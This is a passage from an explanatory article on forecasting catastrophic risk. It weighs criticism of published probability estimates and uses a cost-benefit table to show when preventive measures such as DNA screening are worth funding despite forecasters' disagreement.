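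The modellers concede part of this. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and recommend them for comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. The modellers' main reply is that publishing numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call the risk "serious" may mean very different things, but if one thinks criminals attempt 150 attacks a year and the other thinks 400, they know what evidence to look for. The modellers also point out that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their methods and learned from failures along the way, though this is only partly reassuring because the world survived those failures.

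How much the uncertainty matters depends on what a preventive measure costs. If a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage, a measure is worth its cost when it cuts the annual probability of catastrophe by more than that cost divided by $1 trillion. The table applies this test to the middle half of the forecasters' estimates, from 0.005 to 1 per cent.

| Annual cost | Cut in risk needed | If the risk is 0.005% | If the risk is 1% |
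|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.001 points | Worth it if it removes a fifth of the risk | Worth it if it removes a thousandth |
| $1 billion | 0.1 points | Never worth it | Worth it if it removes a tenth |
| $10 billion | 1 point | Never worth it | Worth it only if it removes all of the risk |

A government can adopt the $10 million measure without settling the disagreement between forecasters, provided the measure works reasonably well. The same is true of many ways of reducing vulnerability, which often bring other benefits that the table leaves out. The decision on the $1 billion measure does depend on which forecasters are right, because one group would consider it a bargain and another a waste of money. A government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to make that decision, and if it rejects the measure, it is acting as if the risk were low.

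Reducing vulnerability also requires setting priorities, which depend partly on probabilities. A health ministry that can fund vaccine stockpiles or DNA screening, but not both, has to judge which kind of outbreak is more likely and how much each measure would help. Mila's objection is strongest against a policy that depends on one precise figure, such as allowing an AI model's release because its estimated risk is 0.9 per cent and the limit is 1 per cent. It is much weaker against using a rough risk model to find the step where a safeguard would help most.
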